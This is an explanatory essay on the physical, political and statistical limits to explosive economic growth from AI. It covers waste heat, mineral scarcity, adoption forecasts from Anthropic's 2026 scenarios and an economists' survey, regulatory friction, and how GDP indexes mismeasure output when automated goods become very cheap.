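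Even large stocks of fuel would not last long if energy use grew fast. The world's coal, oil, gas and uranium resources would cover present energy use for about a thousand years, but they would run out in nine and a half years if energy use doubled every year. The seas contain enough deuterium, a form of hydrogen that fusion reactors could use as fuel, to last 25 billion years at the present rate of energy use. Nachtrieb and Smith calculate that it would last about 147 years if energy use grew 15% a year.

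### Waste heat

Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. A planet warms until it radiates as much energy as it receives, and the radiation rises with the fourth power of temperature. If human activity adds heat equal to a fraction *w* of absorbed sunlight, the new temperature is

*T* = *T*<sub>0</sub>(1 + *w*)^(1/4).

Waste heat equal to 1% of the sunlight Earth absorbs would raise the average surface temperature from 288 kelvin (15°C) to 288 × 1.01^(1/4) ≈ 288.7 kelvin, a warming of 0.7°C. At 10%, the warming would be about 7°C, and at 100%, about 54°C.

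The real figures would be higher, because warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat. Waste heat equal to 1% of absorbed sunlight would be 2.4 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface, about 60% of the effect of doubling carbon dioxide. Climate scientists' central estimate for such a doubling is 3°C of warming, so this much waste heat would warm the planet by nearly 2°C. Energy use would reach this level after only six doublings.

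The physicist Tom Murphy made the best-known version of this argument on his blog in 2011. If energy use grew 2.3% a year, it would rise tenfold every century, and waste heat would bring the Earth's surface to the boiling point of water in about 400 years. Murphy used this calculation to argue that growth in energy use has to stop well before then, whatever the source of energy.

Nachtrieb and Smith find that growth of 15% a year would shorten the time until the Earth boils to 67 years. But 15% is the recent growth rate of AI's electricity use, and their formula applies it to all energy use from the start. World energy use has grown by only 2.1% a year since 1964. AI uses about 1.5% of the world's electricity, or roughly 0.3% of its energy, and starting from AI's share instead would delay boiling by about 40 years. The Earth would also become uninhabitable long before it boiled. In their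 separate simulation, deuterium burning continues until 2200, decades after the Earth would have boiled according to their formula.

Solar power on Earth causes less of this warming because it uses sunlight that would mostly have become heat anyway. It still adds some if dark panels cover bright ground. Suppose desert sand reflects 35% of sunlight and a panel reflects 10%. The panel absorbs an extra 25% of the sunlight, so if it is 25% efficient, each joule of electricity comes with a joule of additional heat, the same as with fusion. Panels on dark ground add much less heat, and painting other surfaces white could offset some of the added heat.

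### Scarce elements

Binder's solar system would run short of some materials before it ran short of sunlight. He compares the amounts it would need with known reserves, which are the deposits companies can profitably mine today. All figures are in millions of tonnes.

| Element | Needed for 100 TW | Needed for 1,000 TW | Needed for 6,000 TW | Reserves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caesium | 0.31 | 3.1 | 18 | at most 0.19 |
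| Iodine | 9.1 | 91 | 541 | 6.3 |
| Tin | 1.2 | 12 | 74 | 6 |
| Nickel | 26 | 259 | 1,546 | 140 |
| Copper | 88 | 884 | 5,269 | 980 |
| Iron | 2,751 | 27,512 | 163,971 | 87,000 |

Demand for caesium and iodine, both ingredients of the perovskite, would exceed reserves by the time solar power reached 100 TW, after little more than two doublings of world energy use. Seawater contains plenty of iodine, at a higher cost, and Binder thinks other panel designs could do without caesium. Copper is harder to replace in all its uses, although aluminium can also carry current. Binder expects a copper shortage only once panels cover most of the land. But the known resources in his table, including deposits not yet profitable to mine, would run out at about 1,700 TW, when panels would cover a little over a quarter of the land. Undiscovered deposits would have to supply the rest of the copper.

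These amounts cover only the power system. Robots, factories and buildings would also need copper and nickel. But metals stay usable after a panel wears out, so recycling could supply much of the replacement material.

Davidson and Hadshar doubt that minerals would stop growth, because people have always found substitutes, better mining methods or ways to use less. One reader replied that limited land kept people near subsistence for most of history. Modern industry has done better, but it grew slowly enough to have decades to find substitutes. If energy use doubled every year, it would rise from 100 TW to about 6,000 TW in six years. Lower-grade ore also takes more energy and equipment to process, perhaps more than the twofold rise in equipment that Binder allowed for. Scarcity would therefore probably slow growth well before any element ran out.

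### Moving industry off the planet

Shulman expects waste heat to become a reason to move industry into space. Computers would be among the easiest things to move, because they can send results such as drug designs back to Earth by radio, which releases almost no heat. People could then have the benefits of a much larger economy without covering the oceans with solar panels.

The Sun emits about 2.2 billion times as much energy as the Earth intercepts, so energy use could double another 31 times. That would take about 730 years at 3% annual growth, 31 years if energy use doubled every year and 14 months if it doubled every two weeks. Binder's payback times do not apply in space, though, because his solar film relies on mines, factories and power lines on the ground.

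Once growth depends on reaching other stars, the speed of light limits it. The number of stars a civilisation can reach rises with the volume of the sphere it occupies. If the sphere has radius *X* and its edge moves outward at the speed of light *c*, its volume grows at a proportional rate of 3*c*/*X*, which falls as the sphere gets larger. Nachtrieb and Smith use this to calculate that growth of 15% a year would have to end at a radius of 20 light-years. If energy use doubled every year, the doubling would have to end at 4.3 light-years, roughly the distance to the nearest star, though energy use could still rise more slowly after that.

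### Whether value can grow without more energy

Output is measured by value, so it could keep growing after energy use stopped growing if people got more value from each joule. World output has already been growing about one percentage point a year faster than energy use. At that pace, value per joule would rise by 14% in the 13 years that yearly doubling would take to use up the Earth's sunlight. It would have to rise much faster to make a significant difference.

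Karnofsky argues, in another Cold Takes post, that growth can't continue forever, even with better use of resources. If output grew by 2% a year for 8,200 years, it would be about 3 × 10^70 times as large as today. Our galaxy contains fewer than 10^70 atoms, so each atom would have to support several economies the size of today's. He considers this implausible and concludes that growth can't continue at its recent rate for another ten thousand years. If output doubled every year, it would reach the same size in 234 years.

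One reply to Karnofsky's argument is that value depends on how atoms are arranged as well as how many there are. A novel is worth more than the same amount of ink and paper, and there are vastly more possible arrangements of atoms than atoms. But someone still has to read the novel, which takes time and energy. The reply weakens the argument but does not show that value can grow forever, because a vast number of possible goods does not mean people can get unlimited value from them.

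Murphy argues that if energy use stops growing, output must eventually stop growing too. Otherwise, unless energy became more expensive relative to other things, it would fall to a tiny share of total spending, and eventually one person could afford to buy the world's entire supply. Murphy thinks this is impossible for something everyone needs.

Under the weak-link formula, output can still rise 20-fold if energy accounts for 5% of costs when its supply stops growing, everything else becomes unlimited, and the elasticity of substitution is 0.5. Energy becomes more expensive, so its share of spending rises. Murphy's conclusion holds when the elasticity is below 1, although output may double several more times first.

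There is far more room to save energy in computing than in making materials. Today's chips do about 10^13 calculations per joule. Davidson and colleagues estimate that ordinary computing could eventually reach about 3 × 10^19, which is close to Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information. That would be a three-million-fold improvement, or more than 21 doublings, while the energy efficiency of steel and aluminium production can only double about once more. The economy could therefore grow for much longer on a fixed energy supply if demand were mostly for computation rather than for buildings.

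But the Baumol effect would limit the gain. In Shulman's example, energy becomes a thousand times more plentiful and skilled thinking millions of times more plentiful, so an hour of a lawyer's time becomes extremely cheap compared with a slice of toast. People would then spend more of their income on things like housing or food.

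## Adoption, law and politics: forecasts for 2030

Machines that can do a job add nothing to output until people use them, and firms, regulators and voters influence how soon they do. Economists at Anthropic published scenarios in September 2026 that treat the speed of adoption as an assumption. In the most extreme scenario, the US economy is growing 15% a year by 2030. A survey published six months earlier asked economists and other groups to judge the obstacles to adoption. The median economist expected growth of only 3.5% a year in the late 2040s, even if machines overtake people at most kinds of work by 2030.

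### Anthropic's three scenarios

In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) treat the US economy as a collection of tasks, such as reviewing a contract or taking a patient's history. (Jones is Charles Jones, who also co-wrote the weak-link simulations.) People perform each task many times, sometimes with AI and sometimes without. AI affects only cognitive work, which here means management, professional, sales and office jobs. Its effect on productivity is roughly

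labour's share of income × share of tasks AI can affect × share of those tasks for which people use it × gain per use.

The middle scenario gives 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 ≈ 0.032, or about 3%. The 0.45 is a natural logarithm, equivalent to 57% higher productivity. GDP rises more, by 8.3%, because automated work needs computers and other equipment, so firms invest more and the capital stock is 14% larger.

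| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of those tasks for which people use it | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain per use | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP at 2025 prices | $34.1 trillion | $36.3 trillion | $44.4 trillion |
| Growth, continuous rate | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |

The dollar figures come from Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, an interactive guide to the model. Growth of 15% doubles output in 5.0 years if compounded annually and in 4.6 years if compounded continuously. The paper's 15.4% is a continuous rate, so output rises by 16.6% a year. The United States has never sustained growth that fast, but it is about half the threshold for explosive growth.

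Growth of 15% a year could not last in the model, which has no robots. Cognitive jobs employ 62.4% of US workers. Suppose AI did all their work at no cost, everyone who lost a job moved to the remaining 37.6% of tasks, and investment kept up. With the paper's elasticity of 0.5, output would rise by a factor of (1/0.376)², or about seven. An economy growing 15% a year would reach that level in 13 years. AI also speeds up research in the model, but this adds well under 1% to productivity by 2030. Korinek and colleagues call that estimate a likely lower bound because they leave out some of the feedback between research and automation.

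### How much adoption matters

Adoption is one of three main differences between the scenarios. The product of the table's first three rows, with the gains as logarithms, is 20 times as large in the extreme scenario as in the modest one. Wider use contributes a factor of 3, the larger number of tasks a factor of 2.5, and the larger gain per use a factor of about 2.7.

According to the paper's equations, the extreme scenario would raise GDP by about 43% if everyone who lost a job found another. (Unemployment reduces this to the published 32%.) Reducing adoption alone, from 60% to 20% of the tasks AI could affect, would cut the 43% gain to about 12%. In the modest scenario, raising adoption from 20% to 60% increases the gain only from 1.6% to about 5%. Slow adoption therefore reduces the gain much more when AI is very capable, although even very wide use of a mediocre AI would not transform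 the economy.

The extreme scenario requires adoption to accelerate sharply. Korinek and colleagues estimate that in mid-2026 AI could affect 14% of tasks and was used for about a tenth of those, or 1.4% of all work. To reach 30% by 2030, AI's share of work would have to double about every nine or ten months. In late 2025, 18% of US firms used AI, most of them for few tasks. The paper assumes its adoption figures for 2030 and gives no probability for any scenario, so it can show how slow adoption would affect growth but doesn't predict how quickly adoption will happen.

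Anton Korinek, who leads Anthropic's research on the economics of transformative AI, also says in Michigan Public's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy* (2026) that an AI that can do amazing things has no economic impact if nobody uses it. He expects the next year or two to show how quickly AI spreads, according to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026). But the early data may be hard to interpret, because the scenarios barely differ before 2028 and other economic shocks could hide the difference.

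Anthropic sells the technology whose effects it is estimating, and investors may value the company more highly if they expect AI to transform the economy. Its estimate of which tasks AI already affects also relies on how people use its own model, Claude. But the extreme scenario would make a poor advertisement, since nearly 18% of cognitive workers are unemployed in it. Some outside economists who read a draft saw that scenario as more of a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated effects already visible in the data. More than one argued that the economic model may underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress.

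The model leaves out politics, but its results suggest where resistance to AI could come from. In the extreme scenario, wages in cognitive jobs are 11.5% lower than they would be without AI. Workers as a group earn almost exactly what they would have without it, so the gain in output goes to owners of capital. A transfer of about 9% of GDP could restore cognitive workers' lost income and still leave everyone else much better off, but according to the paper, growth does not produce such transfers by itself. Most American workers now have cognitive jobs. If they lost income while the economy boomed, many would presumably vote to restrict AI, so the fastest scenario could face the most resistance.

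### What economists and forecasters expect

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) report a survey of 69 economists, 52 AI specialists from companies and policy organisations, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Superforecasters are people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took each person about eight hours. Respondents forecast US growth overall and under three scenarios for what AI can do by the end of 2030:

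- **Slow.** AI is a capable assistant. It can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take a skilled person a day, and robots can unload the dishwasher in some homes.
- **Moderate.** AI can do almost all freelance programming jobs that take five days, and driverless taxis can go anywhere a person can drive.
- **Rapid.** AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It can compress years of research into months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory.

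An ability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable as people are today, so the rapid scenario comes close to the transition. According to the instructions, the scenarios describe what AI can do, not how widely people use it, and regulation, social norms or technical difficulties could delay its use. Each respondent's forecast for the rapid scenario therefore includes their own estimate of that delay.

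Economists gave the slow scenario an average probability of 39%, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%. These are the median growth forecasts, as annual averages over five years:

| Group | 2025–2029, overall | 2025–2029, rapid scenario | 2045–2049, overall | 2045–2049, rapid scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI specialists | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
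| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

The forecasts for the late 2040s are more informative about the effect of the rapid scenario, because the earlier period ends in 2029 and in the scenario AI has until the end of 2030 to reach the abilities described. Even the later forecasts are far below 30% a year, and the economists' forecasts are below the 4.1% a year that the United States averaged from 1951 to 1973.

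Forecasts varied widely around the medians. A quarter of the AI specialists expected growth of at least 10% a year in the late 2040s under the rapid scenario. Karger and colleagues combined all the economists' probability estimates for that scenario, which gave a one-in-ten chance of growth above 8.4%.

Economists' most common reason for expecting so little growth was that new technology spreads slowly and unevenly. They pointed to electricity, cars and personal computers, which took decades to raise productivity noticeably. Many also mentioned shortages of energy, chips and data centres, or unrelated problems such as trade wars and an ageing population.

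If slow adoption spread the 32% gain in Anthropic's extreme scenario over twenty years, it would add about 1.4 percentage points a year to growth, close to the 1.5 points between economists' forecasts for the slow and rapid scenarios in the late 2040s. But Anthropic's scenario has no capable robots, while the survey's rapid scenario does. Most economists therefore seem to expect AI to raise output less in total as well as more slowly.

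Their forecasts of AI use support the same conclusion. In the rapid scenario, the median economist expected people to use generative AI in 24% of working hours in 2030 and 62% in 2050. An economy that used AI this widely would have overcome much of the resistance to adopting it. If it still grew by only 3.5% a year, the slow growth would have to be partly due to low gains from each use or work that machines still can't do.

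Karger and colleagues also tested whether economists disagree mainly about AI itself or about its economic effects. For growth in 2025–2029, disagreement about growth within the same scenario made up 16% of the variation in forecasts, and disagreement about which scenario was likely made up 0.3%. Each forecaster's own uncertainty accounted for nearly all the rest. This contradicts Tom Cunningham's earlier argument that people disagree about growth mainly because they disagree about how capable AI will be. However, some of the disagreement within a scenario may still be about AI's capabilities, because two people who both imagine "rapid" progress could be picturing different systems.

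The survey is better evidence of what economists believe than of what would happen. Only about 3% of the experts invited completed it, though weighting the economists by experience and region changed the results little. The survey website prominently displayed past growth rates, which may have pulled forecasts toward those rates. In a separate panel surveyed in early 2026, economists gave the rapid scenario a median probability of 20%, compared with 10% in the first survey, but their growth forecasts were similar. The median computer scientist on that panel expected growth of 5.5% a year in the late 2040s under rapid progress, which is also far from explosive.

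Members of the public seem to expect AI to be capable but its use to be limited. In a separate survey of 10,980 American adults for Anthropic's paper, the median respondent thought that by 2030 AI would be able to do six of eight listed cognitive tasks as well as a professional, but that people would use it for only 40% of the work it could do. When Korinek and colleagues ran each person's answers through their model, the median gain in GDP was 8.6%, close to their "substantial" scenario.

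### Slow adoption by firms

Friction can delay fast growth, make it slower or prevent it altogether. If AI offers a one-time gain in output, slow adoption by firms usually lowers the growth rate by spreading that gain over more years. A 32% gain adds about 7 percentage points a year to growth if it takes four years, compared with 1.4 points if it takes twenty. The economy ends up the same size in both cases, but with slow adoption it never grows very fast.

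If automated industry can reproduce itself, however, slow adoption mostly postpones fast growth, as in Binder's calculation for robot-run industry that starts very small. Early adopters can reinvest their output and expand, so late adopters do not necessarily hold them back. This holds only if early adopters can buy what they need and sell what they make. An automated drug company would still depend on hospitals to run its trials and on doctors to prescribe its drugs.

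### Permits and grid connections

A temporary halt to data-centre permits, such as the one Texas introduced in August 2026, delays growth. Growth can resume at its earlier rate if approvals keep up with demand after the halt ends. In the meantime, developers may build in another state.

A permanent waiting period affects every new project, but it need not slow growth much if firms can apply early. With a three-year wait and output doubling every year, a firm would have to apply now for permission to operate at eight times its present size. It would need to predict demand well, and the authorities would have to accept applications for factories that nobody is ready to build. If firms pay for land and equipment before the wait begins, the delay ties up capital and lowers the growth rate, just as slow construction does.

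A limit on the number of approvals is far more restrictive. Suppose regulators and grid operators can approve new capacity equal to at most a tenth of today's each year. Capacity grows by 10% in the first year, but only by 5% a year once it has doubled and by 1% a year once it has grown tenfold. Fast growth would therefore require the approval process to expand as fast as industry. AI could help with the paperwork, but public hearings and court appeals would still take time.

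In Anthropic's model, the elasticity of capital supply roughly measures how easily an economy can add capital. The value of 3 in the main scenarios means the capital stock grows by 3% for each 1% rise in the rent that capital earns. With a value of 1, the extreme scenario's gain in GDP falls from 32% to 21%. If the economy could add any amount of capital without raising its price, the gain would be 43%. Korinek and colleagues chose a fairly high value because firms can finance computing capacity in a world market and build it in a year or two. Long waits for permits or grid connections would be a reason to choose a lower value.

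### Legal bans

A law that bans AI from certain work has the same effect as a technical obstacle to automating that work, for as long as the law lasts. The law does little to slow industry if factories can expand without that work. If they can't, growth can stay fast only until industry runs out of people to do the work.

Unlike technical obstacles, laws can be repealed, and keeping them becomes more expensive as machines improve. Voters may hardly notice a rule that raises the price of legal advice by 10%. They might object if the rule made legal advice a hundred times more expensive than necessary, although lawyers would then have even more reason to defend it.

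A national ban also leaves other countries free to automate. It lowers growth in the country that adopts it, but stops worldwide growth only if other countries impose similar limits or depend on something the banning country controls.

### Slowing AI development

Governments or companies could also slow AI development itself. A pause before the transition would delay fast growth but might not change its later speed. Growth might even be somewhat faster afterwards if firms used the pause to build power stations and chip factories.

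Slower AI progress, even without a pause, would lower the growth rate by spreading the gains over more years. If AI took seven years instead of three and a half to advance from its mid-2026 level to the extreme scenario's 2030 level, and adoption slowed in proportion, the gain in GDP from that advance would arrive about half as fast. Anthropic thinks that scenario would probably require AI that improves itself. Restricting the use of AI in AI research could therefore prevent the scenario from happening by 2030, even if firms could still use the AI systems they already had.

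Only a permanent limit on AI's abilities would prevent the transition altogether. Under such a limit, existing systems would still spread through the economy and raise output, but only as much as their abilities allowed.

### Why friction might dominate

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish between progress in AI research, the development of useful products, and adoption. They argue that adoption depends on how quickly people and organisations can change, so it could take decades even if research advances quickly. Factories gained little from electric motors until owners redesigned buildings and reorganised work. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect particular caution where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine.

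This argument is persuasive for existing organisations, where AI has to fit in with staff, records and equipment. It is less persuasive for a new company that AI systems run from the start, which would have no old routines to replace but would still need permits, customers and legal permission to operate. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AI will escape human control or make human work unnecessary, so they are partly disputing that the transition will happen rather than estimating how fast the economy would grow after it.

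In a 2023 debate in the magazine *Asterisk*, the economist Matt Clancy argued that better ideas would not be enough for explosive growth, because people still have to test them, build things with them and accept the results. Tamay Besiroglu, co-author of the review with Erdil, replied that the enormous gains from automation would give people strong reasons to remove these obstacles. Both arguments are plausible, but for different obstacles, since more money can shorten a queue for equipment much more easily than a long safety trial.

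In his essay series *AI and Leviathan* (2023), Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, describes how AI could overwhelm institutions designed when complex work was slow and expensive. If filing a lawsuit cost almost nothing, for example, courts could receive far more cases than they could hear. Governments might respond by automating the courts, but until they did, businesses could have trouble enforcing contracts. Rapid adoption of AI in one part of society might therefore slow growth elsewhere.

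### Whether competition would wear friction down

Binder expects competition to overcome much of this resistance, because countries that held back would fall behind economically and militarily. Even if most people preferred slow growth, the fastest-growing producers would make up a rising share of the economy.

Suppose a country with 5% of world output allows full automation and grows by 38% a year, Binder's figure after allowing for construction delays and consumption. The rest of the world bans full automation and grows by 3%. If relative prices stay the same, the fast country produces half of the world's output after ten years, and world growth is then about 20%. World growth passes 30% after 14 years, so a ban covering 95% of the world economy would delay explosive growth by over a decade but not prevent it.

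The calculation assumes that the fast country can obtain everything it needs. A few countries that control essential equipment, such as machines for making advanced chips, might be able to hold the fast country back without a worldwide agreement. It would also need enough land, energy and minerals. Its neighbours might threaten it instead of copying it.

Competition has not always made countries adopt profitable technology. Several have restricted nuclear power or genetically modified crops for decades while others used them. But the economic cost of these restrictions was modest, and a country without nuclear power did not fall behind by a factor of ten within a decade. These examples show that political resistance can last, but they are weak evidence that it would survive a growth gap of 35 percentage points a year.

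Erdil and Besiroglu do not think regulation rules out explosive growth, but they consider the strength of the regulatory response one of the main open questions. To prevent explosive growth for the rest of the century, restrictions would have to cover nearly every country able to automate and last for decades. If a worldwide ban had a 2% chance of breaking down each year, it would have a 64% chance of failing within fifty years. The ban might last longer if people continued to see AI as dangerous, and a breakdown would not guarantee 30% growth. Still, regulation can delay explosive growth much more easily than it can prevent it permanently.

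## Measuring output when machine-made goods become very cheap

Official growth might stay below 30% a year even if no law slowed automation and factories multiplied their output a hundredfold in a decade. Statisticians weight each product by its price to combine different products, such as shirts and haircuts, into one total, and automation on this scale would change relative prices enormously. They could measure the same decade of production as growth of 48% a year or 1% a year, depending on which prices they use.

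### One decade, six growth figures

Suppose people spend $50 on machine-made goods and $50 on human services. Over ten years, the quantity of goods rises 100-fold and their price falls 1,000-fold relative to services, while the quantity of services doesn't change. If the price of services also stays the same, spending on goods falls to $50 × 100 / 1,000 = $5.

At the old prices, the later goods are worth $5,000 and the services $50, for a total of $5,050, or 50.5 times the original $100. At the new prices, the later output is worth $5 + $50 = $55 and the original output is worth 5 cents + $50 = $50.05, so the later output is only about 1.1 times the original. The results differ because the old prices give goods the weight they had when they were scarce, while the new prices give them very little.

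A Fisher index is the geometric mean of these two figures, √(50.5 × 1.1) ≈ 7.4. It treats both years alike, but when the figures are this far apart, averaging them is no reason to think the true figure is near the middle.

With a chained index, statisticians measure growth over short periods, update the weights each time and multiply the results. If they could do this continuously, growth at each moment would be the average of the products' growth rates, weighted by their shares of spending. Suppose quantities and prices in the example change by steady percentages. Goods start with half of all spending and end with $5 out of $55, or 9%, so their growth counts for less and less. Spending on goods per dollar of services falls from 1 to 0.1, and adding up the weighted growth along the way gives

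((1 + 1) / (1 + 0.1))² ≈ 3.3.

The exponent is 2 because the quantity of goods rises by two powers of ten while spending on them falls by one.

| Method | Output multiplied by | Annual growth over the decade |
|---|---|---|
| Old prices | 50.5 | 48% |
| Fisher index, first year against last | 7.4 | 22% |
| Chained yearly, using the previous year's prices | 4.5 | 16% |
| Chained yearly, using a Fisher index | 3.4 | 13% |
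| Chained continuously | 3.3 | 13% |
| New prices | 1.1 | 1% |

Chaining is the standard way to measure real GDP growth, as the economist Philip Trammell (2025) notes in *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth*. The United States chains a Fisher index, and European countries generally chain growth measured at the previous year's prices. Under both methods, measured growth would be well below the 30% threshold for explosive growth, even though the quantity of goods rises 58% a year.

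Yearly chaining works less well when change is faster. If the whole change happened within one year, the American method would give the 7.4-fold rise instead of the 3.4-fold one, unless statisticians updated their weights more often.

The continuous figure has a clear meaning if everyone has the same tastes and divides their spending the same way whether rich or poor (what economists call common, homothetic tastes). In the example, such tastes imply an elasticity of substitution of two-thirds, and people end up exactly as well off as they would be with 3.3 times as much of both goods and services. Even unlimited goods could raise the total only fourfold, because goods are a poor substitute for services.

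Without those tastes, the result also depends on whether price or quantity changes first, even if the economy starts and ends in the same place. If people first bought 100 times as many goods at the old price, and the price fell afterwards, a continuously chained index would rise 50.5-fold. If the price fell first and the quantity rose later, the index would rise 1.1-fold. Real economies are unlikely to follow either path, but new products can cause a similar problem.

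### How new goods can slow measured growth

Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, describes an economy that produces only food, with output growing 5% a year. Someone then invents the string quartet, and performances grow 1% a year once they are common. People get less and less from extra food, so they spend a rising share of their income on music. Measured growth falls from 5% towards 1%, even though there is just as much food as before and people now have music too. If the quartets later disappeared, measured output would fall, leaving GDP lower than if nobody had invented them, even though the amount of food would be the same.

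His 2025 example starts with one good whose output grows 2% a year. An advance then automates all production and makes a second good possible. For 14 years, productivity rises 30% a year for both goods, and people spend all their extra income on the second one. By then, they spend $66 on it for every $1 they spend on the first. After that, output of the first good doubles every year and output of the second stops growing. The first good makes up 1/67 of spending, so measured growth is 100% / 67 ≈ 1.5% a year. Without the second good, measured growth would be 100%, but everyone would be worse off.

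In a third model, the quantity of every good eventually becomes infinite, yet GDP growth stays constant because spending shifts to newer goods just fast enough to offset the accelerating quantities of old ones. Trammell compares this to books. Readers can get unlimited free digital copies of the *Canterbury Tales*, so they spend their money on new books, which are still scarce. He tentatively suggests that something similar has kept growth steady in the leading economies. Horii (2025), in *Non-Exponential Growth Theory*, also tries to explain steady GDP growth through new goods, with a constant number appearing each year.

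These examples differ from the Baumol effect because the slow-growing goods didn't exist before. Jess Riedel argued in a comment on Trammell's 2025 post that the difference is small. Measured growth slows in the same way if the second good was always available but people started buying it only once they had enough of the first. In both cases, it slows because people tire of the fast-growing goods and turn to slower-growing ones. Riedel saw little reason to think that AI would cause this more than earlier advances did.

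The examples prove that fast physical growth doesn't have to produce fast GDP growth. They are weaker evidence that GDP growth will actually be slow, because they assume that output of new goods grows more slowly than output of old ones. Trammell notes that output of many recent inventions, such as computer chips, has grown faster than that of older goods. He gives two reasons why new goods might still grow more slowly: researchers have to divide their effort among more products, and production often speeds up only with experience. But he doesn't consider the argument a very strong reason to expect slow growth after full automation.

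Valuing output at fixed prices would not solve the problem, because it overstates the value of goods that have become very cheap. A transistor cost about $1,000 in 1949, according to Riedel, and the world now makes nearly a sextillion (10^21) a year. At the 1949 price, transistors alone would be worth roughly ten billion times current world output. Trammell gives the example of an ocean turning into orange juice. Output at last year's prices would be enormous, but the only gain would be free orange juice for people near the coast.

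### New, better and free products

Trammell's slowdown would occur even with perfect statistics, but real statistics also miss some gains, which makes measured growth too low. A new product has no earlier price to compare against, so statisticians usually start from its first observed price. If someone would have paid $2,000 for the first smartphone and bought it for $500, the $1,500 benefit never enters GDP. Statisticians may also add a product to their index late. If its price halves every year and they add it three years late, they miss an eightfold fall.

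In principle, statisticians could start from the lowest price at which nobody would buy the product. *The Digital Economy, GDP and Consumer Welfare* (Diewert and Fox, 2017) derives an explicit term for what a new good adds to welfare. But the starting price is hard to find because nobody observes it in a shop.

**Quality change** causes a similar error when a product improves but keeps its name. If a new computer costs the same as last year's and is twice as fast, its price for a given performance has halved. Statisticians try to account for this with hedonic adjustment, which estimates what each of a product's characteristics is worth. Conversable Economist's *Is GDP Failing to Capture AI* (2026) shows how large the adjustment can be. The official US price index for computers and related goods fell by about three-quarters between 2005 and 2018, which doesn't mean that shop prices fell that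 much.

The best-known study of missed quality change, Nordhaus's *Do Real Output and Real Wage Measures Capture Reality* (1994), estimated the price of light itself instead of the price of the things people buy to produce it. A lamp that gives ten times as much light from the same fuel makes light much cheaper, even if lamp and fuel prices stay the same. Our World in Data presents his results from 100,000 BCE to 1992 as the hours of work needed for 1,000 lumen-hours, roughly the light an old 100-watt bulb gives in 40 minutes.

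Nordhaus found that traditional price indexes had understated the growth of lighting output by a factor of 900 to 1,600 since the beginning of the nineteenth century. If the gap built up steadily until 1992, the indexes missed growth of 3.6% to 3.9% a year. But lighting is a small part of spending. If its share were 1%, the error would lower measured total growth by only about 0.04 percentage points a year. The whole economy could have grown much faster than the statistics show only if the errors for other products were of similar size, and few products have improved as much as lamps.

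A broader estimate finds a smaller but still large error. City Journal's *Yes, GDP Is Flawed, but in Which Direction?* describes a study in which US consumption of goods, excluding services, rose 10.3-fold between 1900 and 1990 according to existing price indexes, but 39-fold after adjusting for quality. That raises annual growth from 2.6% to 4.2%. In one of the study's examples, $5.98 bought a plain gingham dress in 1922 but an ornate all-silk dress by 1928.

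**Free services** have no weight in GDP because they have no price, so using more of them adds nothing directly to it. This also makes measured growth too low, but estimates of the shortfall are small. Erdil and Besiroglu cite one study in which counting free content would have raised US growth by 0.03 percentage points a year from 1995 to 2014, when growth averaged 2.5%. Other estimates are in the tenths of a percentage point. The GDP-B project, which Trammell describes, asks people how much they would accept to give up a service such as a search engine.

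GDP also leaves out unpaid work at home, so it can overstate or understate growth when work moves between the home and the market. When a family starts eating at restaurants instead of cooking, GDP rises even if the meals are no better. If household robots brought cooking, cleaning and repairs back into the home, the robots would count towards GDP but the work they did for their owners would not.

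AI combines several of these problems. In *Measuring the AI Economy*, Korinek and McKelvey (2026) find that AI output is hard to isolate in existing statistics and suggest separate accounts alongside GDP. Their summary, as quoted by Global Advisors, puts the US AI sector at about $250 billion in 2025, growing roughly 2,600% a year after adjusting for quality. The sector is less than 1% of US GDP, but its growth would add nearly three percentage points to US growth if all AI output went to final users. The calculation also assumes that value rises as much as computing capability, which is doubtful when much of the extra capability makes little difference to the user.

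In *The Nvidia-sized hole in US GDP statistics* (2026), Epoch AI estimates that official figures understate US growth by about 0.3 percentage points because they omit most of the income Nvidia generates in the country. They miss this income because Nvidia designs chips but has other firms make them. The gap could reach 2 points by 2028.

### Production by machines for machines

GDP counts only value added, so it doesn't separately count intermediate inputs, such as the steel in a machine. In the two-industry economy that makes $50 million of steel and $100 million of machines, total sales are $150 million but GDP is $100 million.

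GDP includes new machines and factories as investment, even when they are used to build more machines and factories. It excludes intermediate inputs, such as the steel used to make machines, but this does not affect the growth rate if steel and machine output grow at the same pace. The exclusion matters when supply chains change. If AI systems began to buy thousands of small services from one another before delivering a finished product, their transactions could grow explosively while GDP hardly moved. GDP growth would then understate the growth in machine activity, though it would correctly measure the growth in final output.

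GDP can also overstate growth because it doesn't subtract the capital that wears out. Solar film that lasts one year, for example, would count as new investment every time robots replaced it. If an economy switched to such short-lived equipment, its GDP could jump even if people and new factories got no extra electricity.

A person's food and housing count toward GDP as consumption, but the electricity a firm uses to run an AI worker is an intermediate input, which GDP does not count separately. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that if output excludes what AIs consume, explosive growth requires more AI workers to raise consumption per human. This could make explosive growth harder, because doubling the number of consumers is easier than finding twice as many things for each of them to enjoy.

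Erdil and Besiroglu argue that demand could grow a great deal before it limited output. In most countries, giving everyone the living standard of the richest residents would raise GDP by orders of magnitude, even without new technology. Binder estimates that bringing the whole world up to the level of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. That is only three or four doublings, so if industry doubled every year, the question of what else people want would arise within a few years. Erdil and Besiroglu also consider it possible that AIs could own property and spend money, in which case AI consumption would add to demand.

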